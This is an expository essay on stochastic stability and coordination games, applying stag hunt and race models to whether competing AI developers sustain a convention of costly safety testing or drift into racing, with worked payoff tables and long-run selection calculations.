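# Stochastic stability and the long-run selection of safety conventions among competing AI developers

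## Conventions, risk dominance and long-run selection

Stochastic stability is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It identifies the patterns of behaviour that a group follows most of the time over a very long run, when its members keep adjusting to one another and occasionally make mistakes. Economists have used it to study customs such as which side of the road people drive on or which commodity they accept as money. It also bears on AI developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI systems. If several developers each spend weeks testing a new model for dangerous abilities, although any one of them could skip the tests and release sooner, stochastic stability can help explain what keeps them testing and whether the practice would last.

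### What holds a convention in place

A convention is a way of acting that each player (any person or firm making a choice) wants to follow as long as enough others do. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) describes it as a pattern that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and gives railway gauges as an example of what happens without one. In the nineteenth century, wide-gauge railways often met narrow-gauge ones, and workers had to move the freight from one set of wagons to another.

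AI developers could settle into a safety convention, in which all take costly precautions, or a racing convention, in which all skip them for speed. Several motives could sustain either one. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, distinguishes coordination (a driver keeps left where others do, to avoid a crash), the threat of disapproval or punishment (a queue turns on someone who pushes in), and conscience (a traveller tips a waiter he will never see again). A developer might likewise keep testing because its rivals do, because customers or governments would punish it for stopping, or because the people in charge think testing is right. Most of the theory deals with coordination, but it can also cover the other motives, since a fine or a bad conscience lowers the payoff from dropping the practice.

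None of these motives guarantees a good convention. Young points out that norms grow out of accident and precedent, and that an inefficient norm can be very hard to dislodge once expectations have settled on it.

### A stag hunt in numbers

The standard example is Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a deer only if each stays at his post, when a passing hare tempts one of them to leave. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats the story as a prototype of the social contract and finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, which moves only if both row.

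Take two hunters, each of whom must choose between stag and hare without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are payoffs, the value of each outcome to the hunter making the choice:

| Own choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 2 |

If the other hunter chooses stag, stag yields 4 and hare yields 3. If the other chooses hare, hare yields 2 and stag yields 0. So when both hunt the same animal, neither would gain by switching alone. Such an outcome is called a Nash equilibrium. A coordination game has two or more of these equilibria, and the best action depends on how many others take it. If "stag" stands for taking precautions and "hare" for racing, two careful developers do best, a lone careful one does worst, and a racing one gets something whatever its rival does.

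The most influential definition of convention, from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, does not quite fit this game. Lewis required that everyone conform and expect others to conform, that everyone prefer general conformity once all but one conform, and that the same would be true of some alternative practice. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher Seumas Miller objected with a stag hunt much like the one above, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. In the game above, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other hunts hare, so he would rather the other hunted stag. Mutual hare hunting therefore fails Lewis's test, and mutual stag hunting then fails too, because it lacks a conventional alternative. Mailath's *Do People Play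 Nash Equilibrium?* (1998) uses the term more loosely, for an equilibrium of a coordination game in which everyone does the same thing. This usage suits developers better, because a racing developer may well wish that its rivals were careful even when racing is the convention.

Promises also carry less weight because each hunter wants the other to hunt stag, whatever he plans to do himself, and so has reason to promise stag. Mailath reports the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1990 conclusion that in such a game an agreement to cooperate gives no information about what the players intend, and they may not keep it. A developer planning to race would likewise want its rivals to pledge caution, and would have every reason to pledge it too.

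Mutual stag hunting is payoff-dominant, meaning that every player does better in it (4) than in the other equilibrium (2). It is also risky. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, can expect ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 from stag and ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5 from hare. Hare is therefore risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-action game, where both players face the same choices and payoffs, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

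Let *p* be the probability that the other hunter chooses stag or, in a large group whose members meet at random, the share of the others who do. Stag then yields 4*p* and hare yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so the two are equal at *p* = 2/3. Players switch to stag when *p* is above this critical share and to hare when it is below. The critical share depends only on what a player loses by deviating alone. That loss is 4 − 3 = 1 from mutual stag and 2 − 0 = 2 from mutual hare, so the critical share for stag is 2/(1 + 2). An action is risk-dominant when its critical share is below one half. The critical share for hare is one third, so hare is risk-dominant.

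The result depends on the payoffs. If the reward for a joint stag hunt rises from 4 to 5, the critical share falls to 1/2 and neither action is risk-dominant. At 6, the critical share is 2/5, and stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. A larger shared benefit therefore helps, but stag becomes risk-dominant only if that benefit outweighs what each player can get without relying on anyone.

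Young's *Social Norms* illustrates this with two commodities that can serve as money or as jewellery. A commodity has value as money only if one's partner accepts the same commodity, but it has value as jewellery either way. The risk-dominant commodity is the one with the higher sum of money value plus twice the jewellery value. A commodity worth 4 as money and 1 as jewellery (5 in all, 6 on the weighted sum) is therefore risk-dominated by one worth 1 as money and 3 as jewellery (4 in all, 7 on the weighted sum). For developers, the counterpart of jewellery value is what a precaution, or a lead in the race, is worth to a firm whatever its rivals do.

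### The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium

People often describe a race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, which is not a coordination game. With Skyrms's payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Defecting is better against both a cooperator (4 to 3) and a defector (2 to 1), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium and there is no equilibrium selection problem. However many players cooperate by mistake, the others have no reason to follow.

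Repetition can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, each round leads to another with probability 0.6, so play lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators expect 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When a defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector expects 7 and the cooperator 4. Conditional cooperation is now the best reply to itself (7.5 to 7), and so is constant defection (5 to 4), so the game has two equilibria. The critical share of conditional cooperators is again 2/3. If the chance of another round is below one half, constant defection is the best reply to both strategies and the dilemma remains. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether developers expect to meet again and can see and respond to what a rival did. Even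 when they can, Skyrms stresses that repetition only replaces one problem of cooperation with another, the problem of trust.

### A ball between two valleys

Suppose many hunters repeatedly meet in random pairs and occasionally reconsider their actions. A revision rule specifies how they change them. Theorists most often use best reply, under which a hunter chooses the action with the highest payoff against the others' recent play. When 70 per cent hunt stag, stag yields 2.8 and hare 2.7, so hunters who reconsider choose stag and the share rises until everyone hunts stag. When 60 per cent hunt stag, stag yields 2.4 and hare 2.6, so the share falls to zero. The set of states from which adaptation leads to a given convention is its basin of attraction. Here hare's basin covers two thirds of the range of possible stag shares and stag's covers one third.

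A mistake is any choice that departs from the revision rule, whatever its cause. Without mistakes, the group stays at the first convention it reaches, which is determined by its starting point. Once players make mistakes, no convention is permanent.

A ball rests on a track with a shallow valley and a deep one, and every so often someone kicks it. After most kicks, friction brings it back to rest at the bottom of the same valley, but occasionally a kick carries it over the ridge and it settles in the other. Where the ball goes next depends only on where it is now and on the next kick. A random process like this, in which the odds of each next state depend only on the current state, is called a Markov process.

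For example, the ball might escape the shallow valley with probability 1/10 each day and the deep one with probability 1/100. Over a long run, it must cross the ridge equally often in each direction, give or take one crossing. If *x* is the share of time it spends in the shallow valley, then *x*/10 = (1 − *x*)/100, so *x* = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It spends the other 91 per cent in the deep valley. These shares are the stationary distribution, the share of time the process spends in each state over an unlimited run, and they do not depend on where the ball started.

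The shallow valley's share of the time falls as hard kicks become rarer. If one hard kick is enough to leave the shallow valley but leaving the deep one takes two on the same day, the escape probabilities are ε and ε², and the shallow valley's share is ε/(1 + ε). That is 9 per cent when ε is 1/10, as before, 1 per cent when ε is about 1/100, and 0.1 per cent when ε is about 1/1,000. As ε approaches zero, the deep valley's share approaches 100 per cent. A state that keeps a positive share of the time in this limit is called stochastically stable, and here only the deep valley qualifies. With no kicks at all, the ball would stay in whichever valley it started in, so the result for very rare kicks differs from the result for none.

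In the stag hunt, a convention's stability depends on the share of the group that must err before best reply moves everyone else to the other convention. That share is about a third when everyone hunts stag and about two thirds when everyone hunts hare, so the hare convention is more stable. Skyrms writes that with small chance variation the population spends almost all its time hunting hare, a result that theorists proved in general form in 1993. For developers with payoffs like these, the racing convention would prevail in the long run even though every one of them would prefer the safety convention.

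### Where the idea came from

Hume described self-sustaining conventions of this kind in 1739, and Lewis described them in game-theoretic terms in 1969, building on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. The idea that a population might reach an equilibrium without anyone calculating it is nearly as old as the equilibrium concept. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, quotes a passage from Nash's 1950 doctoral dissertation that imagines large numbers of participants who do not understand the whole game but gather evidence about which strategies do better.

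It remained unclear which equilibrium they would reach. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) tried to settle this by reason alone, using criteria that would yield one solution for every game. They defined payoff dominance and risk dominance, and gave precedence to payoff dominance where the two conflicted, as in the stag hunt. Harsanyi reversed this order in 1995. The 1988 solution deliberately ignored a group's past because it was meant to follow only from the game's structure.

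Stochastic stability came out of evolutionary biology. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Dean Foster and Peyton Young started from the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare mutants cannot displace once it is common. In the stag hunt both actions pass that test, and a group following either convention returns to it after a small push if nothing else disturbs it. Foster and Young defined stability for a system under continual random disturbance and showed that it differs from both evolutionary stability and recovery from a single small push. Imhof (2005) describes theirs as apparently the first paper to add random shocks to the replicator dynamics, a standard continuous-time model in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average.

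Earlier theorists had also used mistakes, but only in players' reasoning about what they would do if someone made one. Blume observes that the mistakes in the new approach are real shocks to the group. Foster and Young applied these shocks to the population as a whole, and the papers that followed, including those of 1993, built them into each individual's choices.

### What an answer has to specify

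Developers who adapt to one another and sometimes err may spend most of their time in either the safety convention or the racing convention. Payoffs fix the critical share, but the long-run outcome also depends on how developers revise their choices and what kind of mistakes they make. Developers that copy the most successful firm may end up in a different convention than developers that each work out a best reply. Blume sets out one model in which a player errs with the same small probability however much payoff it loses, and another in which errors that lose more are rarer. The first better suits a developer that drops its safety tests by oversight, and the second one that does so after weighing the loss.

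The number of developers matters because a third of them can go wrong together far more easily when there are six firms than when there are six hundred. Who deals with whom matters too. Skyrms describes a group in which everyone deals with one central player who changes course less often than the rest. When that player switches, in either direction, the others probably follow within two rounds, and the group spends about half its time at each convention instead of nearly all of it hunting hare.

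Long-run selection can also be very slow. In the example of the ball, at ε = 1/1,000 the average wait is a thousand days in the shallow valley and a million in the deep one. A smaller ε makes the prediction sharper but also lengthens these waits. Szabó and Fáth caution in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that when mistakes are rare or the population is large, a group can take a huge time to leave a convention that is not stochastically stable, which clearly limits the concept's practical relevance. A safety convention that would lose in the long run could therefore still outlast the race between AI developers.

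## The race game and when mutual safety can sustain itself

A safety convention can persist or erode only if developers are playing a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Which game they play depends on what a developer gains by skipping precautions, what it risks, and who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Much of the evolutionary work on AI races starts from one model of that choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds the model for two developers and then extends it.

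### The rules of the race

Two developers race to dominate some field through AI, which takes *W* development rounds at the careful pace. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and if both finish together they split it. Their existing products also earn a total of *b* per round, which they share in proportion to their speed.

In each round a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play reduces its payoff by *c* and moves it forward one step. Unsafe play doesn't reduce its payoff and moves it *s* steps, where *s*, the speed advantage, is greater than 1. At *s* = 1.5, a developer that always plays unsafe finishes in 100 rounds a race that takes an always-safe developer 150.

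A developer that skips precautions faces two risks. In each round that it does so, others find out with probability *p_fo*. Nobody then uses its product that round, so it earns nothing and a careful rival takes the whole market. The developer may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of a setback is *p_r* if it always skips precautions, and is proportional to the share of rounds in which it skips them. Skipping precautions half the time therefore carries a setback risk of *p_r*/2.

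Han and colleagues mostly set *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If nobody is ever found out, a single round then pays:

| Own choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

In a single round, a developer does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn 2 each, while two safe ones earn only 1 each. Precautions therefore only lower payoffs within a round, and the setback risk is the only reason to take them.

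For the race as a whole, Han and colleagues consider three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change course. Conditionally Safe plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. They score each strategy by its average payoff per round, which rewards speed a second time, because a racer collects the prize over fewer rounds. Write π for the round payoffs above, with the developer's own choice first and S and U for safe and unsafe. The averages for the two unconditional strategies are:

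| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | *B*/(2*W*) + π(S,S) | π(S,U) |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/*W* + π(U,S)) | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/(2*W*) + π(U,U)) |

### Three thresholds in the short race

A race is short when the prize, spread over the rounds, dwarfs the market. With *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market 4. The π terms then hardly matter. Dropping them and dividing everything by *B*/(2*W*), which is what each of two careful developers gets, leaves a much simpler game:

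| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) | *s*(1 − *p_r*) |

The analysis now depends on one number, *q* = *s*(1 − *p_r*), the payoff from mutual racing when the payoff from mutual safety is 1. A developer that races against a careful rival gets 2*q*.

- Mutual safety is better for both developers than mutual racing when 1 > *q*, that is, when *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.
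- Mutual safety is an equilibrium when a developer facing a careful rival does not gain by racing. This requires 1 > 2*q*, or *p_r* > 1 − 1/(2*s*).
- Safety is risk-dominant when 1 + 0 > 2*q* + *q*, that is, when *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For *s* = 1.5 the thresholds are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78. Han and colleagues derive the conditions for mutual benefit and for risk dominance. They do not derive the equilibrium condition, which determines whether a safety convention exists, but it follows from their matrix in one line of algebra.

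Han and colleagues use their two conditions to define three zones. Below 0.33 is the "innovation zone", where racing is better for developers and they race. Above 0.78 is the "compliance zone", where safety is better for them and the simulated developers, who copy whoever does well, mostly play safe. In the "dilemma zone" between the two, safety would be better for everyone, but the developers end up racing.

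The equilibrium condition cuts the dilemma zone in two. These are the payoffs at four levels of setback risk, with *s* = 1.5:

| *p_r* | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Racing is better for both |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Stag hunt, racing risk-dominant |
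| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Stag hunt, safety risk-dominant |

At *p_r* = 0.5, a developer with a careful rival gains 0.5 by racing, so mutual safety would collapse as soon as either developer reconsidered, even if neither made a mistake. At 0.7 the same developer loses 0.1 by racing, so mutual safety narrowly sustains itself. The critical share of careful developers is *q*/(1 − *q*), or 82 per cent at *p_r* = 0.7 and 18 per cent at 0.9.

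Han and colleagues recommend regulation throughout the dilemma zone. Between 0.33 and 0.67 it would have to be permanent, because careful developers are always tempted to stop being careful. Between 0.67 and 0.78 temporary regulation might be enough, because once all developers are careful, none has a reason to stop.

Racing is an equilibrium at every setback risk below 1, because a developer that is careful alone gets none of the prize, while one that races has some chance at half of it. Including the small π terms lowers this threshold only slightly, to *p_r* = 0.99 when *W* = 100. So even in the "compliance zone", if everyone is already racing, nobody gains by being the first to stop.

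The speed advantage influences the three thresholds less than one might expect. At *s* = 2 they are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83, and as *s* falls towards 1 they approach 0, 0.50 and 0.67. Even with a tiny speed advantage, mutual safety cannot sustain itself unless racers have at least an even chance of losing everything, because the slightest lead wins the whole prize.

Conditional safety does not help in the short race. In Skyrms's repeated dilemma, a conditional cooperator loses only one round to a defector, but here the lost round decides the race. The racer is half a step ahead after round one, and the conditional developer then moves just as fast but never catches up. With *W* = 100, the conditional developer averages about 2 per round, while the racer averages about 152 before accounting for the setback risk. A sequel, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive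 incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), notes that reciprocity usually has the opposite effect in repeated dilemmas, and turns to rewards and punishments instead.

### The long race

When *W* is very large the prize hardly counts and developers live off the market. Always Safe then earns 1 against itself and 0.6 against a racer, and Always Unsafe earns 2.4(1 − *p_r*) against a careful rival and 2(1 − *p_r*) against another racer. The thresholds shift as follows, with *B* = 10,000 and nobody found out:

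| Setback risk above which … | *W* = 100 | *W* = 2,500 | *W* very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutual safety pays more than mutual racing | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| mutual safety is an equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| safety is risk-dominant | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| racing is no longer an equilibrium | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

A longer race makes mutual safety less attractive to the developers as a group, but easier to sustain. A careful developer now keeps a share of the market instead of losing everything to a racer. The range in which both conventions can sustain themselves shrinks from 0.67–0.99 to 0.58–0.70. Above 0.70, a developer does best to be careful whatever its rival does, so its caution does not depend on a convention.

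Conditional safety now works because losing the first round barely lowers a developer's payoff when there are a million more, and after that the racer has no careful rival left to exploit. Han and colleagues find that Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant against Always Unsafe once *p_r* exceeds 0.25, compared with 0.64 for Always Safe. The 0.25 threshold needs some care because it assumes that a conditional developer facing a racer gets a payoff of 2, with no deduction for setbacks, although such a developer plays unsafe in every round but the first. Omitting the deduction makes sense if setbacks strike only the winner of the race. The sequel describes the risk that way, and Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) build it into the version they gave to human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The omission does not fit the rule that each developer's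 risk grows with its own share of unsafe rounds.

If the conditional developer bears the ordinary risk, it earns 2(1 − *p_r*) against a racer, exactly what another racer would. The threshold for risk dominance is then 0.50, the same risk above which mutual safety earns developers more than mutual racing. Developers therefore no longer end up racing when mutual safety would be better for them, and the safety convention becomes very sturdy. A conditional developer among racers gives up almost nothing and gains whenever it meets another conditional developer, so above 0.50 a small number of them could move a racing group to mutual safety. In the short race, they would first have to make up most of the group or, at the highest risks, a fair part of it.

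The last change sets *p_fo*, the chance that unsafe play is found out, to 0.5. Two safe developers still earn 1 each per round. A safe developer facing an unsafe one now earns 1.8, because half the time it has the market to itself. The unsafe one earns 1.2 before setbacks, and two unsafe ones earn 1.5 each. A setback risk of 0.2 lowers these unsafe payoffs to 0.96 and 1.2. Safe play then earns more against both a safe rival (1 versus 0.96) and an unsafe one (1.8 versus 1.2), so everyone plays safe and earns 1, although all would earn 1.2 if all raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the roles of safe and unsafe play reversed. Han and colleagues conclude that in this part of the long race, policy should encourage risk-taking and relax monitoring, the opposite of their advice for the dilemma zone of the short race.

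The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of a population made up only of developers, which leaves out users, bystanders and governments. In the example, each developer gains 0.2 per round from mutual racing and runs a 0.2 chance of a setback. If a setback also harmed outsiders by more than a careful developer earns in the same number of rounds, mutual racing would be the worse outcome for society, and the case for encouraging it would disappear. The same objection applies to the "innovation zone" of the short race. The analysis still supports a narrower claim, that a regulator has to know how long the race is and how large the risk is before it can tell whether enforced caution helps the developers it regulates.

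### Private and shared harm

So far a setback has hurt only the developer that caused it. In their supplement, Han and colleagues let it hurt a careful rival too. With probability *p_r* the rival loses a fraction γ of its payoff, where γ ranges from 0 (purely private harm) to 1 (the careful developer loses as much as the reckless one). This multiplies the careful developer's payoff against a racer by 1 − γ*p_r* and leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

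Shared harm changes none of the thresholds in the short race, because the careful developer gets almost nothing against a racer anyway and losing a fraction of that makes little difference. In the long race, shared harm makes safety harder to sustain. As γ goes from 0 to 1, the setback risk at which Always Safe becomes risk-dominant rises from 0.64 to 0.74, and the one for Conditionally Safe rises from 0.25 to 0.50. A developer's precautions do not protect it from its rival's disaster, so the more of that harm it shares, the less its own caution is worth.

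Han and colleagues leave out the harm that two racers do to each other. Suppose harm is fully shared, so that either racer's setback ruins both. In the short race, each developer's payoff from mutual racing then falls from *s*(1 − *p_r*) to *s*(1 − *p_r*)². With *s* = 1.5, mutual safety becomes better for both at a setback risk of 0.18 instead of 0.33, and risk-dominant at 0.71 instead of 0.78. But it still becomes an equilibrium only at 0.67, because a developer deciding whether to race against a careful rival weighs its own gain against its own risk of a setback and ignores the harm to the rival. The more harm spreads, the wider the range of risks in which both developers would be better off with mutual safety but it is not an equilibrium.

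*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model from the economics of investment under uncertainty. Catastrophe in that paper hits everyone, and a larger one widens the range of conditions under which developers deploy a system even at an expected loss, rather than deterring them from racing. Well-designed private liability does deter them. In terms of the race game, liability converts harm to others into *p_r*. This may be the most useful lesson of the model for a safety convention, since a developer's fear of being ruined by its own shortcuts counts towards the 0.67, but its fear of what AI in general might do to the world does not.

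### Where the stag hunt is fragile

Some of the remaining assumptions matter more than whether risk is private or shared. The following changes all keep the short race and *s* = 1.5, and their effects can be calculated from the same payoffs.

The careful developer gets nothing even when the racer fails. That makes sense if the setback comes after the racer has taken the market, and *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of the same work, assumes that disaster strikes only once the race is over. But a developer ruined by its own product might instead leave the whole prize to its surviving rival. In that case, at *p_r* = 0.7, being careful against a racer yields 1.4 and racing against it yields 0.77. The best response to a racer is then to be careful, so racing is no longer a convention. Under this rule, no combination of *s*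 and *p_r* makes both conventions self-sustaining. Below a setback risk of about 0.53 both developers race, and above 0.67 both are careful. In between, each wants to do the opposite of the other.

The winner-takes-all assumption is just as important. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that most race models make it, although advanced AI may support several successful products. If developers split the prize in proportion to their speed, as they split the market, a careful developer facing a racer gets 40 per cent of it. Mutual safety then becomes an equilibrium once the setback risk reaches 0.44, and mutual racing stops being one at 0.47. The game is a stag hunt only between these two values. Above 0.47, developers do better by being careful whatever their rivals do.

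Safety is harder to sustain if developers can cut a few corners without cutting all of them, as real ones can. Under Han and colleagues' own rule, a developer that plays unsafe in one round out of ten runs a tenth of *p_r*. At *p_r* = 0.9, deep in the "compliance zone", that is a 9 per cent chance of ruin. The developer also moves 5 per cent faster, enough to beat a rival that is always careful and take the whole prize, so its payoff is 2 × 1.05 × 0.91 = 1.91 instead of 1. Unconditional safety therefore cannot hold against small shortcuts, whatever the setback risk. Conditional safety does help here, even in the short race. A rival that copies the shortcut in the next round draws level again, so a small shortcut gains nothing unless the race ends in the round when it is taken.

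This works only if the rival sees the shortcut. In the model, a Conditionally Safe developer always knows what its rival did in the previous round, even when *p_fo* is zero and nobody else finds out. But real AI developers do much of their safety work in private. If a rival learned of a skipped test only several rounds later, it might respond too late, or after the race had ended. A safety convention may therefore depend more on how well developers can monitor one another than on how fast the unsafe ones move.

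The developers in the model are also equally fast. If one were 10 per cent faster than the other at the same level of care, it would take the whole prize when both were careful. The slower one would then gain by racing at any setback risk below 1, so mutual safety would not be an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han found that people playing their version were more inclined to play unsafe when they had fallen behind. On this reasoning, a narrow lead is dangerous but a very large one favours safety, because a leader more than 1.5 times as fast as its rival can take every precaution and still win, and prefers to do so once *p_r* exceeds 0.33.

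Finally, the score is an average per round, so a prize won in two thirds of the time counts 1.5 times as much. A developer that cared only about the size of the prize would behave as if *s* were barely above 1, with thresholds of 0, 0.50 and 0.67. The risk of ruin needed to sustain a safety convention would then be lower, but still 50%.

Nobody knows where real developers stand on this scale. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, concedes that estimating the risks and gains of unsafe development takes data that are usually missing early on. Each developer therefore has to act on its own guess, and the guesses may differ. Suppose one developer estimates its setback risk at 0.6 and its rival estimates its own at 0.8. The rival is in a stag hunt and would stay careful as long as the other did, but the first developer is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race.

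## How rare mistakes select one convention

In the short race, developers can sustain either mutual safety or mutual racing at any setback risk between about 0.67 and 0.99. Which one they would mostly follow depends on how many mistakes it takes to overturn each. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* and Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, both published in *Econometrica* in 1993, turned this idea into theorems.

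### Ten students and two computer systems

Kandori, Mailath and Rob begin with a dormitory where ten students each use one of two computer systems. The students meet at random and can work together only if their systems match. Two students on the better system earn 2 each, two on the worse system earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. Either system can become the convention, since a student who switched alone would have nobody to work with.

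Which system gives students the higher payoff depends on how many use it. When four have the better system, each matches three of the nine others and earns 2 × 3/9 = 0.67 on average, while a student on the worse system matches five others and earns 0.56. When only three have the better system, they earn 0.44 and the rest earn 0.67. Students occasionally replace their computers, and then choose whichever system currently gives the higher average payoff. So the dormitory moves towards the better system if at least four students use it, and towards the worse one otherwise.

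Now and then a student moves out, and the newcomer buys a computer without knowing what the others use. If everyone uses the worse system, four such mistakes are enough to start a move to the better one, but once everyone has switched, it takes seven to start a move back.

The difference between four and seven matters more as mistakes become rarer. Suppose each student errs independently with probability ε per period, and the group settles on one system before the next round of mistakes. There are 210 ways to pick four students out of ten and 120 ways to pick seven, so for small ε the probability that four or more err together is about 210ε⁴, and the probability that seven or more do is about 120ε⁷. The better convention therefore breaks down about 0.57ε³ times as often as the worse one. At ε = 0.1, the exact ratio is about 0.0007, so the dormitory spends about 99.93 per cent of its time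 on the better system, by the same arithmetic as for the ball in two valleys. At ε = 0.01, the ratio is about six in ten million.

### The theorem for two actions

The general model assumes inertia, myopia and occasional mistakes by each player. Inertia means that not every player adjusts at once. Myopia means that those who do adjust respond to what the others are doing now, without forecasting what they will do next. Inertia makes myopia more reasonable, because if few players change course at any moment, what works today will probably work for a while. Inertia fits AI developers well enough, since testing programmes take time to build or dismantle. Myopia fits them less well, because each of a handful of companies can expect its rivals to notice its move and respond.

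Let *N* be the number of players and *z* the number who currently choose action A. The payoffs are:

| Own choice | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | *a* | *b* |
| B | *c* | *d* |

A player who chooses A meets *z* − 1 others who do the same and *N* − *z* who choose B, and so earns [(*z* − 1)*a* + (*N* − *z*)*b*]/(*N* − 1) on average. A player who chooses B earns [*zc* + (*N* − *z* − 1)*d*]/(*N* − 1). Kandori, Mailath and Rob require only that the better-paid action gains players as long as both actions are in use. They put no condition on how fast it gains them. The two averages are equal at the critical level

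*z*\* = [*N*(*d* − *b*) + *a* − *d*] / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

In a coordination game, A gains players when more than *z*\* players use it, and B gains players when fewer do. The dormitory has *a* = 2, *b* = *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, which gives *z*\* = 11/3, or about 3.7.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that as the mistake rate goes to zero, the group spends all but a vanishing share of its time with everyone choosing A if *z*\* is below *N*/2, or everyone choosing B if *z*\* is above *N*/2. (With an odd number of players, the two conventions can tie when *z*\* lies within half a player of *N*/2.) The speed of adjustment does not affect this result because it does not change the number of mistakes needed to cross *z*\*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) give the same condition in whole players. If A pays more once *N*\* players choose it, then leaving the B convention takes *N*\*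 mistakes and leaving the A convention takes *N* − *N*\* + 1, so A is selected when *N*\* is less than (*N* + 1)/2. In the dormitory, *N*\* is 4 and (*N* + 1)/2 is 5.5, so A is selected.

As the number of players grows, *z*\*/*N* approaches the critical share from the stag hunt, so in a large group the long run favours the risk-dominant action. An action's security level is the worst payoff it can bring. A corollary is that if both actions have the same security level, risk dominance and payoff dominance agree, and the long run favours the convention that is better for everyone. In the dormitory, a mismatch yields zero on either system, so the better computer is selected. The corollary does not help developers in the short race, because racing has the higher security level.

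Another theorem covers games with a dominant action, one that is better whatever the other player does. With enough players, the group spends nearly all its time playing that action. At a setback risk of 0.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and the dominant action is racing.

The theory also does little to select a convention when developers want to do the opposite of their rivals, which happens at some setback risks if a ruined racer leaves the whole prize to its competitor. Careful developers then earn more than racers when they are few and less when they are many. If the group adjusts gradually, it stays near a mixture of careful and racing firms, and neither behaviour becomes a convention.

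### Ten developers in the short race

Ten developers now take the place of the students. Each runs the short race against each of the other nine and receives the average payoff. Pairwise races keep the payoffs of the previous section, whereas a single race among ten for one prize would change them. A is safety and B is racing, with a speed advantage of 1.5.

At a setback risk of 0.85, the payoffs are *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.45 and *d* = 0.225. The critical level is (2.25 + 0.775)/0.775, or about 3.9. Four mistakes therefore end mutual racing and seven end mutual safety, exactly as in the dormitory. At a setback risk of 0.70, the payoffs are 1, 0, 0.9 and 0.45, and the critical level is (4.5 + 0.55)/0.55, or about 9.2. One mistake is now enough to end mutual safety, and all ten developers would have to become careful at once to end mutual racing. The same calculation at other levels of risk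 gives:

| Setback risk | *z*\* | Mistakes that end racing | Mistakes that end safety | Long-run convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.2 | 10 | 1 | Racing |
| 0.76 | 6.6 | 7 | 4 | Racing |
| 0.80 | 5.3 | 6 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.82 | 4.7 | 5 | 6 | Safety |
| 0.85 | 3.9 | 4 | 7 | Safety |
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 3 | 8 | Safety |

If each developer errs in one period out of ten, the group races in about one period out of 1,400 when the setback risk is 0.85. When the risk is 0.70, it is careful in about one period out of 6.5 billion. Lowering the risk by 0.15 takes the group from almost always being careful to almost always racing.

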